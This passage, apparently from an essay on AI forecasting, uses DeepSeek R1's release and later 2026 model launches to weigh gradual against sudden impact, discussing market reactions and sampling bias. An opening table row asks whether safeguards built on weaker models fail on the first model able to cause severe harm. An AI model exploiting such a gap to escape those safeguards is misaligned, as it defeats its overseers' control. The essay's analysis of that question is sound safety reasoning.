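| Safeguards developed on weaker models still hold on the first model able to cause severe harm | 0.7 | 0.2 | 78% |
| Those safeguards fail in a way no weaker model had shown | 0.3 | 0.8 | 27% |

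The last two observations have to come from a model far stronger than R1. They concern whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, which Yudkowsky and OpenAI both identify as the point of disagreement. R1 provides no evidence on that because it was no stronger than o1. Researchers could have used R1 to make the comparison of adaptation if they had found groups that differed only in their earlier exposure.

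### What later releases add to a single case

People discuss R1 as an example because it became famous, which makes it a poor sample. Most reasoning models released that winter caused no shock, including Kimi k1.5, released the same day as R1, and DeepSeek's own free preview in November. Studying only R1 makes a cheap new model look far more disruptive than it usually is. AI Impacts acknowledges the same problem with its list of inventions.

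Several changes arrived together, including a low price, open weights, a readable reasoning trace and a free app, and nobody can tell from one week which of them caused which effects. It is also impossible to know what would have happened if DeepSeek had given R1 to researchers first, then to paying customers, and published the weights in the summer.

Markets stayed calm after V4's release in 2026, so open weights alone were not enough to cause a sell-off. Two other releases that year support the view that the cost claim drove the fall in chip shares in 2025. Kimi K3, which came without a claim about cost, hurt rival model makers more than Nvidia, while V4.1-Flash, which came with a promise of hardware savings, hurt memory makers.

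None of these is a clean comparison, because everyone involved had already lived through R1. If investors reacted more calmly in 2026, it may be because people adapt after one shock, which would favour gradualism, or because the later models were less surprising. Separating the two explanations would require an audience that had never heard of R1, which no longer existed by then.
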